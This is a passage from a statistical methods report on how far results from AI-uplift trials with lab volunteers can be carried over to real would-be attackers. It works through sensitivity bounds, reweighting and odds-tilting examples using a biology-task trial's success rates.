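Devaux and Egami (2022) developed a related measure, external robustness, which also runs from 0 to 1, but here higher values mean a more robust result. It estimates how different a population would have to be from the experiment's participants for the average effect to vanish, and it needs only the experiment's own data. Their software package, *exr*, provides two benchmarks, 0.14 and 0.57, labeled with two kinds of sample used in social science: probability surveys and workers recruited through Amazon's online marketplace MTurk. Neither benchmark was meant for differences between volunteers and attackers.

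In the package's worked example, a job training programme, external robustness is 0.35. The package also describes the population in which the programme would have no effect. Its members are on average a year and a half younger than the participants, and 84% of them have no high-school diploma, compared with 78% of the participants. The package then repeats the calculation after subtracting a margin for sampling error. The programme's effect just misses statistical significance, so the adjusted score is 0, which means that the claim of a positive effect is in doubt even if the population stays the same.

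The same adjustment would give a score of 0 to the Active Site trial's cell culture result, which also fell just short of significance.

### When attackers resemble none of the volunteers

All of these measures reweight the participants, but attackers may not resemble any subgroup of them. If some attackers belong to a type with no volunteers, pₖ is zero for that type and the divergence is infinite, even if there are few such attackers. The search for the nearest population therefore excludes every population that contains them. Spini regards this as natural, since a trial has no data on such people and their effects could be anything. He is right for a policy that covers only people like the participants, but for misuse the missing people may be the ones who matter most.

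Huang (2024), in *Overlap Violations in External Validity*, shows that the resulting error is simple to express:

**error = (share of the target population unlike any participant) × (difference in average effect between the people represented and those missing).**

Suppose 14% of attackers are trained specialists of a kind the invented trial did not recruit, and the rest resemble the volunteers. If the specialists gain 60 points, the average uplift is 0.86 × 13.5 + 0.14 × 60, or about 20 points, and the second developer's conclusion no longer holds. The largest uplift in any group of volunteers was 34 points, so the trial provided no evidence that a gain of 60 was possible.

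A narrow trial can look more robust than a broad one. If the researchers had recruited only the two middle groups, with uplifts of 5 and 15 points, no reweighting could have raised the average above 15. The s-value for a 20-point threshold would have been 0, the best possible score, compared with 0.89 when all four groups take part. Huang describes this as a paradox in earlier work on external validity. Recruiting similar people reduces the variation in effects an analyst can see, but it also shrinks the population the result can apply to.

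Recording more characteristics does not solve the problem. In Huang's example, a trial of cash grants in northern Uganda, every participant had completed an application and passed a screening. Even if the researchers had measured initiative perfectly, they would have had no data on people who had too little to apply.

In the extreme case, no attacker resembles any volunteer, and then, as Huang notes, we cannot learn from the trial how large the effect is in the target population. Every attacker intends harm and no volunteer does, but that makes misuse such a case only if intent is an effect modifier, meaning that it changes how much a chatbot helps with a laboratory task. Intent may not do this by itself, but the persistence, secrecy or training that comes with it might.

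### Starting from the experts' best guess

If the volunteers are the wrong starting point, the analyst can instead measure distances from the attacker distribution that experts consider most likely. The mathematics is unchanged, since p can be any distribution. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) allows the description of the target population to come from a census, a survey or "even a prior", meaning a distribution that expresses someone's beliefs.

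Suppose experts put 40% of attackers in the 0-point group, 30% in the 5-point group, 20% in the 15-point group and 10% in the 34-point group.

| Reference population | Average uplift | Divergence needed to reach 5 points | Divergence needed to reach 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers (25%, 25%, 25%, 25%) | 13.5 points | 0.275 | 0.117 |
| Experts' best guess (40%, 30%, 20%, 10%) | 7.9 points | 0.047 | 0.49 |

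The first developer's conclusion is now the easier one to overturn. The nearest mix averaging 5 points has shares of about 50%, 31%, 15% and 4%. This is almost the same as the mix calculated from the volunteers, but it is less than a fifth as far from the new starting point as that mix was from the volunteers, so the earlier distance of 0.275 mostly reflected how unusual the volunteers were.

The uncertainty in expert estimates also gives a rough scale for these distances. With Righetti's three education types, raising the PhDs' attempt rate to the top of his 90% range changes the attacker shares by a divergence of about 0.20. That change in a single input produces four times the divergence needed to overturn the first developer's conclusion, though the comparison is again loose because the types are different.

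This approach reintroduces some of the judgement it was meant to avoid. Experts who would not defend a list of attacker types with limits now have to give a best guess at the distribution over some list, and a different guess can reverse the ranking, as the table shows. An analyst can at least avoid pooling conflicting views by repeating the calculation from each expert's distribution and reporting the smallest distance.

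A better starting point also does not provide an uplift estimate for attacker types that no trial included. Similarly, Boyarsky and colleagues argue that, without further assumptions, the effect in an experimental setting unlike any already studied could take any value.

They illustrate it with loans to small borrowers in several countries. Six countries allow at most five independent comparisons, too few to separate the effects of the nine features of the lending environment in their model, and adding borrowers within each country does not help. Misuse trials have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose one trial gives supervised volunteers eight weeks, another gives unsupervised volunteers a year, and the uplift is 12 points higher in the second. The difference could come from the extra time, the lack of supervision or both. If the two effects add up, and each is at most 10 points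 in either direction, each accounts for between 2 and 10 points. Recruiting more people to the two trials would not narrow that range, but a third trial that changed only one of the conditions would.

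## Characteristics that nobody measured

The previous calculations changed the mix of attackers but kept each group's uplift fixed, so they still relied on the assumption that attackers gain as much uplift as comparable volunteers. Asiaee and colleagues show that when an unrecorded characteristic such as persistence makes this assumption false, the resulting error is the product of two numbers. The first, moderation strength, is how much the characteristic changes the uplift. The second, imbalance, is how much more or less common the characteristic is among attackers than among comparable volunteers. Researchers cannot estimate either number from a trial that didn't record the characteristic, but experts may find it easier to judge the two separately than to guess the error directly.

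### Strength times imbalance

Take a single attacker type, and suppose that some people of that type are persistent and the rest are not. Persistent people gain τ₁ points from AI and the others gain τ₀. If a share v of volunteers and a share a of attackers are persistent, then

**volunteers' uplift = τ₀ + v(τ₁ − τ₀)**

**attackers' uplift = τ₀ + a(τ₁ − τ₀)**

and subtracting one from the other gives

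**attackers' uplift − volunteers' uplift = (τ₁ − τ₀) × (a − v).**

The error in the estimate is the moderation strength multiplied by the imbalance, so there is no error if either is zero. If persistence adds 20 points to the uplift and is 20 percentage points less common among attackers than among study participants, the true uplift is 4 points below the estimate.

With several types of attacker, the error is each type's strength multiplied by its imbalance, averaged across types using the attacker shares as weights. This generally differs from the average strength multiplied by the average imbalance. In the invented trial where 20% of attackers hold a science degree, suppose a missing characteristic has a strength of 30 points and an imbalance of 10 percentage points among degree holders, and a strength of 5 points and an imbalance of 40 percentage points among everyone else. The error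 is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 2, or 2.2 points. Multiplying the average strength (10 points) by the average imbalance (34 percentage points) would give 3.4 points.

The imbalance compares attackers with volunteers who have the same recorded characteristics. Suppose that 90% of volunteers with a degree are persistent, as are 60% of those without one. Since 80% of the volunteers have degrees, 84% of them are persistent overall. Once the analyst reweights them to match the attackers, 20% of whom have degrees, the figure falls to 66%. If half of all attackers are persistent, the average imbalance is 16 percentage points. An expert who compared attackers with the volunteers as recruited would put it at 34 points, more than double the correct figure.

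Experts who won't give exact values may still accept limits. If the strength is at most Γ in either direction and the imbalance at most Λ, the true uplift lies in the interval

**transported estimate ± ΓΛ.**

The developer with a 15-point threshold and an estimate of 10 would change the decision only if ΓΛ reached 5 points. A strength of 10 points with an imbalance of 50 percentage points would be enough, as would a strength of 20 points with an imbalance of 25 percentage points. A yes-or-no characteristic that changes the uplift by less than 5 points could never be enough by itself, because the imbalance cannot exceed 100 percentage points.

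The interval is symmetric, even though experts often have reason to expect the missing characteristic to cause error in one direction. If they agree that persistence raises the uplift and that attackers are less persistent than volunteers, the true uplift must be below 10 points, and the decision stands however large the error is.

### Persistence in the Active Site trial

The problem is easier when the trial recorded the characteristic and only its frequency among attackers is unknown. In *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population*, Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues (2018) use the trial to estimate how strongly the characteristic changes the effect, then vary its assumed average in the target population.

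Their 2016 paper applied the method to a trial of a programme to help people in addiction treatment stop smoking. The programme worked less well for people with more severe cigarette addiction, but a national survey of the target population had no data on severity. Average severity in the trial was about 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Nguyen and colleagues found that the programme would cut smoking by about 10 cigarettes a day if the target population's average severity was 3, and by about 5 cigarettes a day if it was 5.

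The closest available example for misuse is attendance at the Active Site trial. Hong and colleagues repeated their analysis for the 128 participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions or finished all five tasks early. Subtracting that group's cell culture results from the full trial's gives the results for the other 25 participants.

| | Internet only | With AI | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
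| Regular attenders | 62.5% (40 of 64) | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 17.2 points |
| Everyone else | 16.7% (2 of 12) | 15.4% (2 of 13) | −1.3 points |

Taken at face value, the trial's results give regular attendance a moderation strength of 18.5 points. If s is the share of attackers who would persist as regular attendees did, the attackers' average uplift is −1.3 + 18.5s points. That is about 14 points at the trial's share of 84%, and about 8 points if half of attackers persist.

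Half is a plausible figure because, by Righetti's estimates of how quickly attackers drop out, about half of those who put in one month would last for two, roughly the length of the trial.

The calculation shows how to use the identity, but its result is unreliable, mainly because so few people stopped attending. The 95% margin of error on the strength is about 33 points either way, so the true strength could be zero or negative. One more success among the 13 people with AI who stopped attending would raise the estimate for half-persistent attackers from 8 points to 12, and one fewer would lower it to 4. The strength is much smaller, about 6 points, on the trial's intermediate milestone for cell culture, where regular attenders gained 12.5 points and the others about 6 (3 of 13 succeeded with AI and 2 of 12 without).

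Attendance also came after the researchers assigned people to arms, so AI access could affect who is still there in week eight. For example, AI might keep some struggling participants from quitting. If four of the 64 regular attenders in the AI arm would have quit without AI, and all four failed, the uplift among the remaining attenders would be 22.5 points instead of 17.2. Equal numbers of regular attenders in the two arms do not rule this out, since the arms could have lost different kinds of people. If AI does keep people from quitting, that is part of its uplift, which a split by attendance hides.

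The low success rate among the other 25 is partly a result of how the group was defined. Hong and colleagues classed people who left early or missed too many sessions as non-completers, except for the few who had already succeeded. Two people in the AI arm withdrew within 48 hours without using the AI systems. When hardly anyone in a group can succeed, the uplift can't be far from zero. Counting dropouts this way is reasonable for attackers who give up, since they fail too. But it doesn't show how much AI would have helped those people if they had continued, and it applies to attackers only if they give up at about the same stage.

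People who finished all five tasks early also counted as regular attenders. This reverse problem matters less because only nine participants completed even the three core tasks.

### If attackers are more driven than volunteers

The calculation so far has assumed that attackers give up more easily than volunteers, but the opposite is also plausible. The volunteers received hourly pay and a bonus for finishing, which probably kept some of them in the study, while an attacker with a strong ideological motive may need no payment.

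If every attacker persisted, the formula would give an uplift of 17 points, only 3 more than at the volunteers' persistence rate. The increase is small because 84% of the volunteers already persisted. Replacing them with less persistent people could lower the estimate by up to 15 points.

However, a determined attacker could also continue for much longer than eight weeks, and no volunteer did. On cell culture, half of the AI arm had succeeded after about 31 days, compared with 45 days for the internet-only arm. With more time, people without AI might have caught up, in which case AI would help the most persistent attackers least. On a task that almost nobody finishes in eight weeks, people might instead need the extra time to turn AI advice into a result. So even the sign of the moderation strength is uncertain outside the range the trial covered, and Nguyen and colleagues state that their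 method assumes the trial covers the relevant range.

Before assigning volunteers to groups, a trial could measure persistence better by recording how long each one keeps at a tedious task. Active Site collected questionnaires on self-efficacy (confidence in one's ability to reach goals) and perfectionism, which may be related to persistence. But participants completed the baseline surveys at the fifth session, after a few days with or without AI, and the published subgroup tests do not include those two traits.

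### Secrecy, resources and teamwork

Some differences between attackers and volunteers are even harder to account for, because they did not vary among the volunteers. No comparison within the Active Site trial can show how secrecy, poor equipment or working in a group changes the uplift. Analysts therefore have to judge both how strongly each characteristic affects uplift and how much attackers and volunteers differ in it.

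Secrecy could raise or lower the uplift an attacker gets from AI. The trial blocked email and messaging in both arms and let participants read online forums but not post. An attacker who is afraid to ask anyone for help is in much the same position. One who can ask a knowledgeable friend starts with a better chance of success and may need the chatbot less. But a secretive attacker might also use a commercial AI system less freely for fear of leaving a record, which the trial's participants did not have to worry about.

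Resources matter because the volunteers worked in a fully equipped laboratory and chose from an inventory of supplies. Hong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the trial excluded acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory. If an attacker cannot succeed with the equipment they have, good advice adds nothing. But if AI helps people plan and organise as well as carry out laboratory tasks, the trial misses some of the benefit AI provides.

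In a simple model, teamwork can raise or lower the uplift from AI, depending on the task. Suppose that two people work independently and the team succeeds if either of them does. At the trial's cell culture rates, AI would raise the team's chance of success from 80% to 90%, an uplift of 10 points compared with 14 for one person. On a harder task, where AI raises one person's chance from 5% to 10%, the team's chance would rise from about 10% to 19%, an uplift of 9 points compared with 5 for one person. Real teams also divide the work and check each other's mistakes, which this model leaves out.

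If the effects of several unmeasured characteristics add up, so do the errors from leaving them out. Three errors of 3 points each could total 9 points or largely cancel, depending on their directions. Limits on the error from one characteristic at a time are therefore too narrow for a decision that depends on all of them.

### Where linearity matters

For a yes-or-no characteristic, the identity needs no assumption about the shape of the relationship, because two points always lie on a straight line. For a characteristic with many levels, the difference in averages is enough only if each additional unit changes the expected uplift by the same amount, which Asiaee and colleagues assume.

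Suppose AI helps only people who work for more than three months, and gives them 20 points. All the volunteers work for two months, while 80% of attackers stop after one month and 20% continue for six. Both populations average two months, so the linear identity gives an error of zero, but the volunteers gain nothing and the attackers gain an average of 4 points. If experts expect a threshold like this, it is safer to use a yes-or-no characteristic, such as "works for more than three months", and ask how common it is.

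Asiaee and colleagues describe the linear model as a first approximation and report that the limits hold up well under moderate departures from it, but their simulations are less reassuring. When the model is correct, the interval contains the true effect only if the assumed maximum strength is at least as large as the true value. In a harder simulation, where recorded characteristics had a curved relationship with outcomes and moderation strength varied from person to person, coverage did not reach 95% even at the largest strength they tried. An analyst should therefore choose Γ to cover the type with the greatest strength, not the average one.

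Success rates are also difficult to model because they must stay between 0% and 100%. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a linear model may be inappropriate for yes-or-no outcomes, and offer a version in which the characteristic multiplies the odds ratio by a constant factor. That version gives a geometric mean of individual odds ratios. Like any ratio, this mean is hard to convert into additional successes without knowing the attackers' unaided success rate.

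### Robustness values

The size of Γ depends on the units in which the analyst measures the characteristic, so Asiaee and colleagues also express the limit in terms of shares of variation:

**maximum error = σ × √[R²ᵤ × R²ₛ / (V × (1 − R²ₓ))]**

- σ is the standard deviation of individual uplifts among people with the same recorded characteristics.
- R²ᵤ is the share of that variation in uplift which the missing characteristic explains.
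- R²ₛ is the share it explains of the remaining variation in who is a volunteer and who is an attacker.
- R²ₓ is the share of the variation in who is a volunteer and who is an attacker that the recorded characteristics explain.
- V is π(1 − π), where π is the proportion of volunteers in a combined set of volunteers and attackers.

This version requires the strength and the imbalance to be the same for all types. Setting the maximum error to B, the smallest error that would change the conclusion, and rearranging gives the robustness value:

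**robustness value = V × (1 − R²ₓ) × (B / σ)².**

The missing characteristic can change the conclusion only if R²ᵤ times R²ₛ is at least this large.

For the developer in the invented trial, B is 5 points, or 0.05. With equal numbers of volunteers and attackers, V is 0.25, and education explains 36% of the difference between the groups. σ is about 0.52 if whether a person would succeed with AI is unrelated to whether they would succeed without it. The robustness value is then 0.25 × 0.64 × (0.05/0.52)², or about 0.0015, so a characteristic that explains 4% of each kind of variation would be enough.

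A characteristic that explains such small shares of the variation could still be one that half of people have, that changes the uplift by 20 points, and that is 25 percentage points more common among attackers. The shares are small because each person either succeeds or fails, and most of the variation between individuals is luck. An expert should therefore judge strength and imbalance in points, not in shares of variation.

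The trial can't fully determine σ either, because nobody can attempt a task for the first time both with and without AI. Asiaee and colleagues suggest adding the variances of the two arms to get an upper limit. This works if people who would succeed unaided are at least as likely as others to succeed with AI. In the example, this method gives the 0.52 used above. If AI never turns a success into a failure, σ falls to about 0.36 and the robustness value doubles to 0.003.

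For attackers, π is also arbitrary, since there is no sample of them to combine with the volunteers. If volunteers made up 10% of the combined set instead of half, the robustness value would fall from 0.0015 to about 0.0009, even though the attackers and the trial were the same. Two robustness values are therefore comparable only if the analysts chose the same π.

### Errors in the weights

The 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues also offered a method for characteristics that even the trial did not record, but the 2018 paper withdraws it. The method depends on how common the missing characteristic is among the volunteers after reweighting, which the later paper calls "an obscure quantity". Calculating Asiaee and colleagues' imbalance requires the same quantity, which was 66% in the earlier example. Their identity is correct, but to use it, experts must answer a harder question than it seems.

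Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results*, describes the error through the weights instead. To transport an estimate, an analyst can give each volunteer a weight equal to their type's share of attackers divided by its share of volunteers. In the invented trial, this is 0.25 for people with a degree and 4 for people without one. A missing characteristic makes some of these weights too large and others too small. Since the correct and incorrect weights both average 1, the overestimate is

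**correlation between weight errors and individual uplifts × standard deviation of weight errors × standard deviation of individual uplifts.**

This method doesn't require a linear model or any assumption about how the missing characteristic is distributed. Huang also shows that all three sensitivity parameters have upper and lower limits, so an analyst can examine the worst case.

In the example, the weights have a standard deviation of 1.5. Suppose their errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, so that the missing characteristic accounts for 10% of the variation in the correct weights. Individual uplifts have a standard deviation of about 0.6, assuming independence as before. A correlation of −0.17 would then make the estimate 5 points too low, and the extreme case of −1 would make it 30 points too low. That range is too wide to settle anything, and it shows how fragile an estimate becomes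 when a few volunteers represent most of the attackers.

*Sensitivity Analysis when Generalizing Causal Effects from Multiple Studies* (2025) makes the related point that when effects vary a lot between people, even minor imbalances can cause significant error.

Huang tested the framework on a job training programme with 16 sites, using the results from Omaha to estimate the average effect at the other 15. Huang could calculate the actual error because those sites had run the same experiment, but nobody can check estimates about attackers this way.

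### Benchmarks from recorded characteristics

Analysts commonly judge whether a missing characteristic could be strong enough to matter by comparing it with the recorded ones. They leave out one recorded characteristic and calculate how much of the variation in uplift and in group membership it explains. In an example from Asiaee and colleagues, the robustness value is 0.04, and the product of these two shares is 0.02 for age, the strongest recorded characteristic. A missing characteristic would have to be "twice as strong" as age to reverse the result, but because the error grows with the square root of the product, one as strong as age would produce about 70% of the error needed.

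The comparison is informative only if the analyst knows how strongly the recorded characteristics are associated with uplift. In percentage points, the Active Site subgroup results correspond to roughly the following changes in cell culture uplift per standard deviation of each characteristic.

| Characteristic | Best estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI experience | −13 points | −29 to 4 |
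| Biology experience | −9 points | −25 to 7 |
| Nonverbal reasoning | −3 points | −24 to 17 |

An unmeasured characteristic "as strong as biology experience" could therefore change the uplift by 25 points per standard deviation or not change it at all. If attackers differed from volunteers by one standard deviation in that characteristic, the error could be zero or larger than the trial's estimated uplift.

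Noise also tends to make benchmarks too large. In a trial of this size, a characteristic with no effect on uplift would still appear, on average, to raise or lower it by six or seven points per standard deviation. As with subgroup estimates, the strongest of several benchmarks would be the most exaggerated, so conclusions tend to seem more fragile than they are.

The way researchers recruit volunteers can make a benchmark too small. Active Site's volunteers were all novices, so experience could explain little of the variation in uplift. Experience could explain much more of the variation among attackers, who may range from beginners to professionals.

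*Variance-based sensitivity analysis for weighting estimators result in more informative bounds* (2022) adds that a benchmark depends on the imbalance that remains after the analyst omits a characteristic. If an analyst leaves out education but keeps field of study and years of training, weighting on those two will also correct much of the imbalance in education, and education will seem unimportant.

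The other half of the benchmark, the difference between volunteers and attackers, is not based on data. In Huang's example, surveys recorded the education and past earnings of people at all 16 sites. But the analyst has to assume how common each recorded characteristic is among attackers, so the benchmark compares one assumption with another.

It also assumes that the missing characteristics have no more effect than the recorded ones. Researchers tend to record what is easy to ask about, such as education and experience, and there is little reason to expect determination or access to accomplices to matter no more than these.

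Benchmarks may become useful in larger trials that recruit both novices and trained biologists. With present data, the argument must rely on direct judgements about named characteristics. For example, an expert might judge that persistence adds at most 20 points to the uplift, and that the share of persistent people differs by at most 30 percentage points between attackers and comparable volunteers. Together, these judgements imply an error of at most 6 points, and anyone who disagrees can say which of the two numbers they dispute.

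## Bounds that do not require naming the missing characteristic

Multiplying strength by imbalance works only for characteristics someone has thought of, and attackers may also differ from volunteers in ways nobody has listed. Several methods bound the error from all such differences at once. The weakest assumptions give very wide ranges, and each stronger assumption narrows them but requires another judgement about attackers.

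The examples use two results from the Active Site trial. Hong and colleagues found that the success rate for cell culture was 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without it, while the rate for the core sequence was 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it. To keep the arithmetic simple, the examples treat all volunteers as one type and ignore sampling error except where stated.

### Worst-case bounds

Without an assumption relating attackers' success rates to volunteers', the trial does not narrow the possible range of uplift among attackers. Their success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100% both with AI and without it, so uplift could be anywhere from −100 to +100 percentage points.

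Worst-case bounds are more useful when researchers have some data on the people they care about. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (Richardson, Hudgens and colleagues, 2014) describes a hypothetical study of 2,000 people with HIV, of whom 1,400 chose to take the drug AZT and 600 did not. In each group, 500 people died. With no further assumptions, the drug changes the risk of death by between −70 and +30 percentage points. This range is 100 points wide instead of 200 because the study recorded each patient's outcome under one of the two options, whereas nobody has recorded attackers' outcomes either with or without AI.

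Even if most attackers respond like the volunteers, the range of possible uplift can be wide. Suppose 90% of attackers respond like the volunteers and nothing is known about the other 10%. Cell culture uplift is then 0.9 × 13.6 points, plus or minus 10, or between 2 and 22 points. If fewer than 88% of attackers respond like the volunteers, the range includes zero.

### Assuming that AI never hurts

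Many people would accept the assumption that access to AI doesn't make anyone less likely to succeed, which economists call monotone treatment response. This assumption raises the lower end of the range from −100 to 0 but leaves the upper end at 100, because every attacker could still be someone who always fails without AI and always succeeds with it.

The assumption that AI never hurts an attacker is also less safe than it sounds. In the Active Site trial, the models frequently gave wrong sequences for molecular cloning, and a volunteer who trusted one might have found the right sequence without AI. A weaker assumption, that AI leaves no kind of attacker worse off on average, gives the same range. Molinari quotes a 1950 warning by Koopmans and Reiersol against choosing assumptions because they produce an answer, and "AI never hurts" is tempting for that reason.

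Experts may instead be willing to say which population is more successful. In the AZT example, Richardson and colleagues assume that the patients who chose the drug were at least as likely to die as the others would have been under the same treatment, perhaps because they were sicker. Under this assumption, the upper end of the range falls from +30 to −48 points, so the drug must reduce deaths.

The equivalent assumption for misuse is that attackers succeed no more often than volunteers, with or without AI. Under this assumption, uplift could range from −55 to +69 points for cell culture, but only from −6.6 to +5.2 points for the core sequence. The upper bound for the core sequence is 5.2 points because attackers who succeed at most 5.2% of the time with AI cannot gain more than that from it. If the AI arm's true success rate were about 13%, the top of its 95% interval, uplift could be at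 most about 13 points, and a developer with a 15-point threshold would still not restrict the model.

This strong conclusion rests on one qualitative judgement, which is plausible only for some attackers. An untrained person in a poorly equipped room probably does no better than a volunteer in a staffed laboratory, but a trained biologist, or someone who keeps trying for two years, might do much better.

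### A trait that all attackers share

Suppose every attacker has some trait that the trial did not record, and attackers gain as much from AI as volunteers with the same trait. The trial's overall result then limits the uplift among volunteers with the trait, because the results for volunteers with and without it must average to the overall result. *Accounting for Missing Covariates in Heterogeneous Treatment Estimation* (Yamin, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to bound treatment effects for groups that a study did not distinguish.

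Let p be the success rate in one arm and v the share of volunteers with the trait. The success rate among people with the trait is highest if everyone without it failed, and lowest if everyone without it succeeded:

**highest rate = p / v, or 100% if that is smaller**

**lowest rate = (p − (1 − v)) / v, or 0% if that is larger**

The highest possible uplift is the highest rate with AI minus the lowest rate without it, and the lowest possible uplift is the reverse.

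| Task | Volunteers with the trait | Success with AI | Success, internet only | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 80% | 61–86% | 44–69% | −8 to +42 points |
| Cell culture | 25% | 0–100% | 0–100% | −100 to +100 points |
| Core sequence | 80% | 0–6% | 0–8% | −8 to +6 points |
| Core sequence | 25% | 0–21% | 0–26% | −26 to +21 points |

If 25% of volunteers have a trait, the cell culture results place no limits on their success rate in either arm. More than a quarter of each arm succeeded and more than a quarter failed, so the volunteers with the trait could all have succeeded or all have failed.

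On the core sequence, by contrast, only 5.2% of the AI arm succeeded. Even if all of them were among the 25% with the trait, the success rate in that group would be at most 21%. The same reasoning gives a maximum of 26% without AI. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) calls an average "partially transportable" when the data restrict it to a range narrower than 0 to 1. By that definition, the success rates among people with this trait are partially transportable for the core sequence but not for cell culture.

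To get this result, the analyst has to bound each arm separately, as Yamin and colleagues do in an appendix. Their main formula uses only the difference between the arms, which is −1.4 points for the core sequence. It gives −100 to +100 for the 25% trait because it does not account for the low success rates in both arms.

Sampling error widens all of these ranges. For the 80% trait, the range is −8 to +42 points using the cell culture estimate, but −27 to +60 points using the ends of that estimate's 95% interval. The core sequence limits are based on only nine successes. If the AI arm's true success rate were 13%, the maximum uplift for the 25% trait would be about 52 points instead of 21.

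#### Choosing the share

The calculation uses only how common the trait is among volunteers, so the trait doesn't have to be named. Yamin and colleagues estimate this share from the target population, where the trait was recorded, and assume that it is equally common among similar people in the study. That assumption fails here, because all attackers have the trait and some volunteers lack it. Experts have to judge the share among volunteers directly, but this is easier than judging attackers because a survey of similar students could provide evidence.

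However, the "trait" has to include every relevant difference between attackers and volunteers. If attackers are persistent, secretive and willing to take risks, and 80% of volunteers have each characteristic, independently of the others, only 51% have all three. For cell culture, the range for a trait that 51% of volunteers have is roughly −60 to +87 points. A long list of differences therefore makes the bounds useless for a task at which about half of people succeed.

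Recorded characteristics can make the bounds useful again if they predict the trait. Suppose the volunteers consist of two equal groups with identical cell culture results, and 95% of the first group has the trait compared with 5% of the second. Knowing only that half of all volunteers have the trait gives a range of −62 to +89 points. But 95% of the people with the trait are in the first group, and that group's results come mostly from people with the trait. Bounding each group separately and averaging the bounds narrows the range to between 4 and 24 points.

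#### Adding further assumptions

Assuming that AI never hurts is much more informative here than it was for the worst-case bounds. If AI doesn't hurt people without the trait, people with it can contribute at most the full 13.6-point average uplift, so their own uplift is at most 13.6 / v. That is 17 points for the 80% trait and 54 for the 25% trait. The estimated uplift for the core sequence is negative, which conflicts with the assumption. This could easily be due to chance, but an analyst would have to allow for sampling error before combining the estimate with the assumption.

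Yamin and colleagues also let the analyst limit how far the effect for people with the trait can differ from the average effect. If the limit is δ points, averaging gives

**uplift = 13.6 ± δ(1 − v) / v**

when more than half of volunteers have the trait. With δ at 20 points and v at 80%, the range is 9 to 19 points. When half of volunteers or fewer have the trait, averaging adds nothing and the range is simply 13.6 ± δ.

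They tested this version on a trial of a licorice gargle to reduce pain on swallowing after chest surgery. In part of the data, they removed the record of whether patients coughed after the breathing tube came out. They then chose δ by checking how much other recorded characteristics changed the effect. The resulting ranges contained the estimated effects about 95% of the time, while ordinary confidence intervals that ignored coughing did so only 50% of the time. For the Active Site trial, choosing δ this way would depend on the noisy benchmarks described earlier.

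### How attackers' results differ from similar volunteers' results

An analyst can also skip the missing characteristics and describe their combined effect on the results. *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences* does this with a bias function for each arm, which is the volunteers' average outcome minus the average outcome of people with the same recorded characteristics in the target population. If u₁ is this gap with AI and u₀ the gap without it, both averaged over the attackers' recorded characteristics, then

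**attackers' uplift = transported estimate − (u₁ − u₀).**

If attackers' success rate at cell culture is 20 percentage points lower than that of similar volunteers both with and without AI, the uplift stays at 13.6 points. If it is 20 points lower with AI but only 5 points lower without it, the uplift is −1.4 points. An expert's judgment that attackers are less capable than volunteers is therefore not enough to determine whether the trial overestimates uplift.

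The 2019 paper applied the method to two of the ten centres in a trial of peginterferon, a treatment for hepatitis C. It used results from 94 patients at one centre to predict the drug's effect on platelet counts at the other, where trial results were available to check the prediction. The predicted effect would have changed sign only if the two centres' effects differed by more than about 25 to 30 units. For comparison, patients' platelet counts before treatment had a standard deviation of 66 units.

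The researchers decided which gaps to try by looking at how much average results varied across all ten centres, which was about 40 units with the drug and 56 without it. A similar check for uplift would need many trials of the same task with different kinds of people, and no such set of trials exists.

The paper recommends bias functions mainly for outcomes with no upper or lower limit, but success rates must fall between 0% and 100%. About 5% of volunteers with AI completed the core sequence, so assuming that attackers succeed 10 points less often would give them an impossible success rate of −5%.

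### Changing the odds of success

Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2022), in *Global sensitivity analysis for studies extending inferences from a randomized trial*, avoid impossible rates by changing the odds instead. For an outcome that is either success or failure, they multiply the odds of success in each arm by a chosen factor. (The general method, exponential tilting, also works for other kinds of outcome.) If volunteers succeed at rate p and attackers' odds are f times as high, then

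**attackers' success rate = fp / (fp + 1 − p),**

which always lies between 0% and 100%. The table applies this to cell culture.

| Attackers' odds compared with volunteers' | Success with AI | Success, internet only | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.6 points |
| Half as high in both arms | 52.5% | 38.2% | 14.3 points |
| A tenth as high in both arms | 18.1% | 11.0% | 7.1 points |
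| 0.56 times as high with AI, the same without | 55.3% | 55.3% | 0 points |
| 0.75 times as high with AI, 1.33 times without | 62.4% | 62.2% | About 0 points |

Halving the odds in both arms hardly changes the uplift, but multiplying only the AI arm's odds by 0.56 removes it. Smaller changes in each arm also remove it if they go in opposite directions. Overall ability matters only when it moves both success rates close to 0% or 100%, as in the row where attackers' odds are a tenth of the volunteers'.

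If attackers and volunteers had the same odds of completing the core sequence without AI, attackers' odds with AI would have to be about 2.4 times the volunteers' for the uplift to reach 5 points. An expert can judge whether that is plausible without naming the characteristic that would cause it. However, better equipment or more training would probably raise success both with and without AI, so the expert needs a reason why attackers' advantage would be larger with AI.

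The factors also describe who becomes an attacker. Dahabreh and colleagues show that multiplying the odds of success in the AI arm by f is equivalent to assuming that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the odds of being in the target population instead of the trial are f times as high for those who would succeed with AI as for those who would fail. A factor of 0.56 therefore means that people who can succeed with AI are underrepresented among attackers.

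Their example is a heart surgery study that randomly assigned 780 of 2,099 eligible patients to surgery or medical treatment and followed the rest without assigning them a treatment. They varied the odds of death by a factor of up to 2.7, in opposite directions in the two arms, and considered this fairly strong selection. Estimates for the patients outside the trial were more sensitive to these changes than estimates for all eligible patients, because the former depended entirely on extrapolation, as every estimate about attackers does. Opposite changes of that size would put cell culture uplift between −32 and +54 points.

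Choosing the factors is the difficult part, and Dahabreh and colleagues say the best way to obtain them from experts remains uncertain. *Bridge-Anchored Partial Identification of a Target Mean under Outcome-Model Drift* (Lee, Jeon and Yang, 2026) reduces the guesswork by using "bridge" outcomes, which researchers have recorded in both populations and expect to change along with the outcome of interest. One sensitivity parameter then covers the remaining difference. For attackers, records of how far past plotters got might serve as a bridge for success without AI, although those records are few and incomplete. No comparable record exists for attackers using current AI systems, so researchers would still have to use judgement to estimate the gap between the arms.

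### Limits on selection

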